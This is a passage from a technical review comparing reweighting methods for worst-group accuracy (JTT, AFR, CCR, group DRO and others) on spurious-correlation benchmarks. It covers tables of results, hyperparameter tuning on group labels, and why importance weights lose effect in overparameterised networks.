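Learning from Failure's lower WGA is harder to attribute to noise, because it is below JTT's on every benchmark, by 6.4 points on average, and both sets of results come from the same paper. Liu and colleagues were comparing their own method, JTT, with an older one, but they tuned both by validation WGA. Learning from Failure also changes its weights during training, so the result does not isolate the effect of the weighting formula.

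### What the methods cost in mean accuracy

Mean accuracy is easier to compare because it rests on the whole test set. The figures below are in percent.

| Method | Results from | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Liu and colleagues | 97.3 | 95.6 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | 91.2 | 85.1 | 80.8 | 92.5 |
| JTT | Liu and colleagues | 93.3 | 88.0 | 78.6 | 91.1 |
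| AFR | Qiu and colleagues | 94.2 | 91.3 | 81.4 | 89.8 |
| CCR | Zhou and Zhu | – | – | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| Group DRO | Liu and colleagues | 93.5 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 88.9 |

JTT lowers mean accuracy relative to ERM by an average of 4.2 points over the four benchmarks. AFR and group DRO each lower it by 2.8. The largest gap between JTT and AFR is on CelebA, where AFR's mean accuracy is 3.3 points higher with a standard deviation of 0.3 over three runs.

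On CivilComments the order reverses, and JTT's mean accuracy is 1.3 points higher than AFR's. These methods differ in more than their weights. AFR also penalizes changes to the last layer, which limits the loss in mean accuracy whatever the weights are. In the Yelp ablation, where only the weights changed, mean accuracy differed by at most 0.15 points.

Qiu and colleagues also used a fifth benchmark, in which the model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and the spurious attribute is which of two collections an image comes from. Mean accuracy fell much more on this benchmark.

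| Method | Mean accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.3% | 4.4% |
| JTT | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 70.1% | 56.0% |

The attribute hardly predicts the label, since pneumonia appears in 9.5% of the training images from one collection and 8.9% of those from the other. Class-share weights from the true groups would therefore all be close to 1 and would change almost nothing. Most of the 50-point gain in WGA probably comes from raising the weight of the rare class, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well JTT or AFR estimates a propensity. The AFR results also have standard deviations of 6.0 points for mean accuracy and 3.4 for WGA, which are too large to rank the two methods.

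### Why true groups seem to lose on MultiNLI

Weighted sampling by the true groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% on MultiNLI, below JTT's 72.6% and CCR's 75.2%. These figures come from different experiments, which partly explains why methods that guess the groups appear to beat one that uses the correct groups. When Idrissi and colleagues ran JTT themselves, it scored 67.5%, about two points below weighted sampling by the true groups.

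Another part of the difference is which layers are trained on the weighted data. Idrissi and colleagues trained the whole network on it, whereas CCR retrains only the last layer. When Holstege and colleagues applied oracle weights to only the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, close to the original JTT result.

Weighting by the true groups also changes the sampling drastically on this data set, raising pairs with a negation from 7% of the examples to half of the draws. The best run with true groups stopped after two epochs. If an epoch draws as many examples as the training set contains, the model had by then trained on each entailment pair with a negation about 45 times, and had never trained on about a third of the pairs without a negation.

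Idrissi and colleagues argue that this loss of useful data cancels the benefit of removing a mild correlation. A classifier cannot do well on MultiNLI by looking for negation alone, so it has to learn about the sentences anyway. That argument fits the 68.9% they got by cutting the groups to equal size, but it explains less well why JTT scored even lower in the same code.

Group DRO, which raises the weights of groups whose loss is currently high, reached 78.0% with the same exact group labels and the same code. That is 8.4 points above weighted sampling, with standard deviations of about one point, so weights can make a large difference on MultiNLI. Weighted sampling did worse even though its weights matched the inverse group shares more accurately.

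### A shared signal

JTT, AFR and CCR assign different weights to badly predicted examples, but they largely upweight the same ones. Two earlier results suggest that which examples get more weight matters more than how much they get. AFR had nearly the same WGA on Waterbirds with three different functions of the first model's confidence, and replacing every image in JTT's error set with another from the same group led to a drop of only 0.7 points.

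Liu and colleagues also compared JTT with CVaR DRO, which selects examples differently. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training set, always using the examples with the highest current loss. Its WGA was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments, an average of 10.2 points below JTT.

Liu and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1% to 10% of the examples CVaR DRO selected, depending on the point in training, and 19% of JTT's error set. On CelebA, CVaR DRO selected only 13% of the blond men, compared with about 95% for JTT. The comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because CVaR DRO ignores the examples it does not select, while JTT keeps them at a weight of one. Still, changing the selection made a difference of ten points, while changing the formula made a difference of one or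 two. This fits the idea that JTT, AFR and CCR perform alike because they share a signal.

These estimators are also limited by the first model's predictions. Qiu and colleagues found that on CelebA, even a network trained on the true groups could not turn those predictions into balanced weights. Contrastive training, which uses the predictions to pair images instead of weighting them, reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for JTT and 82.0% for AFR.

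### Tuning on group labels

JTT and AFR both use validation data with group labels to tune the strength of the correction, so their different formulas can produce similar weights. On Waterbirds, the two minority groups make up 5% of the training images but get about 39% of the total weight in JTT at its chosen multiplier, and 46% in AFR at an exponent of 4.4.

Idrissi and colleagues measured the value of group labels in training separately from their value in validation. The figures are worst-group accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks. When the validation data had no group labels, they chose the settings with the best mean accuracy.

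| Training method | Settings chosen by mean accuracy | Settings chosen by WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| JTT | 54.4% | 74.1% |
| Classes balanced by sampling | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| True groups, weighted sampling | 61.2% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Using the group labels only to choose ERM's settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.5%, while using them only to weight the training data gave 61.2%. Knowing the exact groups in training added 3.3 points to ERM without validation labels and 4.9 points with them. Validation labels made a much larger difference for both ERM and JTT.

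Like JTT, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO had a lower WGA when Liu and colleagues chose settings by mean accuracy. Learning from Failure fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. CVaR DRO fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. With these settings, all three methods had a lower WGA on both data sets than ERM tuned with group labels.

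Even with validation labels, test WGA depends on which good setting the search finds. For each method and benchmark, Idrissi and colleagues compared the test WGA of the five best settings out of 50. For JTT, the range across these five was 2.0 points on Waterbirds, 2.1 on MultiNLI, 5.7 on CivilComments and 5.8 on CelebA. For class-balanced sampling on CivilComments, WGA ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%. For methods that train on the true groups, the range was at most 2.7 points.

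A fair comparison of estimators needs the same hyperparameter search effort for each one. Error counts have no multiplier or exponent to tune, which is an advantage when group labels are scarce. But CCR has other settings that can compensate for poor weights, including the coefficient on the PNS term. In Zhou and Zhu's sweep on the Yelp reviews, worst-group accuracy peaked at a coefficient of 3, the value they used in the main experiments. If they tuned the coefficient with error-count weights and kept it for the other two formulas, the ablation slightly favours error counts.

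### Weights in networks that fit their training data

The estimators may also give similar results because the weights barely affect the final classifier when the network is large. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weights on unregularised networks fades as training continues. Penalising large parameters or using batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

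A classifier with one input shows why. Suppose a minority example lies at +1 and a majority example from the other class at −1. The classifier's score is s(x − b), where b is the boundary and s is the slope. For examples well on the right side of the boundary, the cross-entropy loss is close to an exponential, so the weighted loss is roughly

w exp(−s(1 − b)) + exp(−s(1 + b)),

where w is the weight of the minority example. For a given slope, the loss is smallest at

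b = −ln(w) / (2s).

A weight of 19 moves the boundary 0.29 away from the minority example when the slope is 5, but only 0.03 when the slope is 50. Without regularisation, training can keep lowering the loss by making the slope steeper, so the boundary drifts back to the midpoint.

In the formula, the boundary depends on the logarithm of the weight, so at a slope of 5, doubling the weight from 19 to 38 moves the boundary only from 0.29 to 0.36. Two estimators whose weights differ by a factor of two can therefore produce similar classifiers even before the effect fades.

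Idrissi and colleagues explain that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, unregularised logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, and their weights have no effect on it. Cutting groups to equal size can change the boundary by removing some of those examples.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a theory of this effect for deep networks. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) explains that when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still affect how well the model generalises, through the margin and through the balance between the training and target distributions. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found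 a strong effect early in training that later faded. It used small synthetic data sets and CIFAR-10 with classes of unequal size, so it did not test spurious correlations.

The best settings on the benchmarks reflect how the weights' effect fades during training. The best run with true-group sampling on Waterbirds stopped after an average of 3 epochs and used the strongest weight decay in the search, while the best ERM run continued for 257. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average WGA fell by 12 points for true-group sampling, 9.9 for JTT and 1.5 for cutting the groups to equal size. Validation labels are valuable partly because they make it possible to stop training while the weights still have an effect.

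Retraining only the last layer is another way to keep the weights relevant. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* treats this as regularisation, because the model has far fewer parameters with which to fit every example. It works less well if the features already separate the classes. CCR retrains its last layer on the same examples it used to learn its features, and on Yelp it has 128 features for 1,810 reviews and a weight decay of only 0.0001. If the first stage fitted nearly all of those reviews, the new last layer could do so too under any of the three sets of weights. AFR avoids this by holding out a fifth of the data, so repeating the Yelp comparison on held-out reviews would give the weight formulas a better chance to produce different results.
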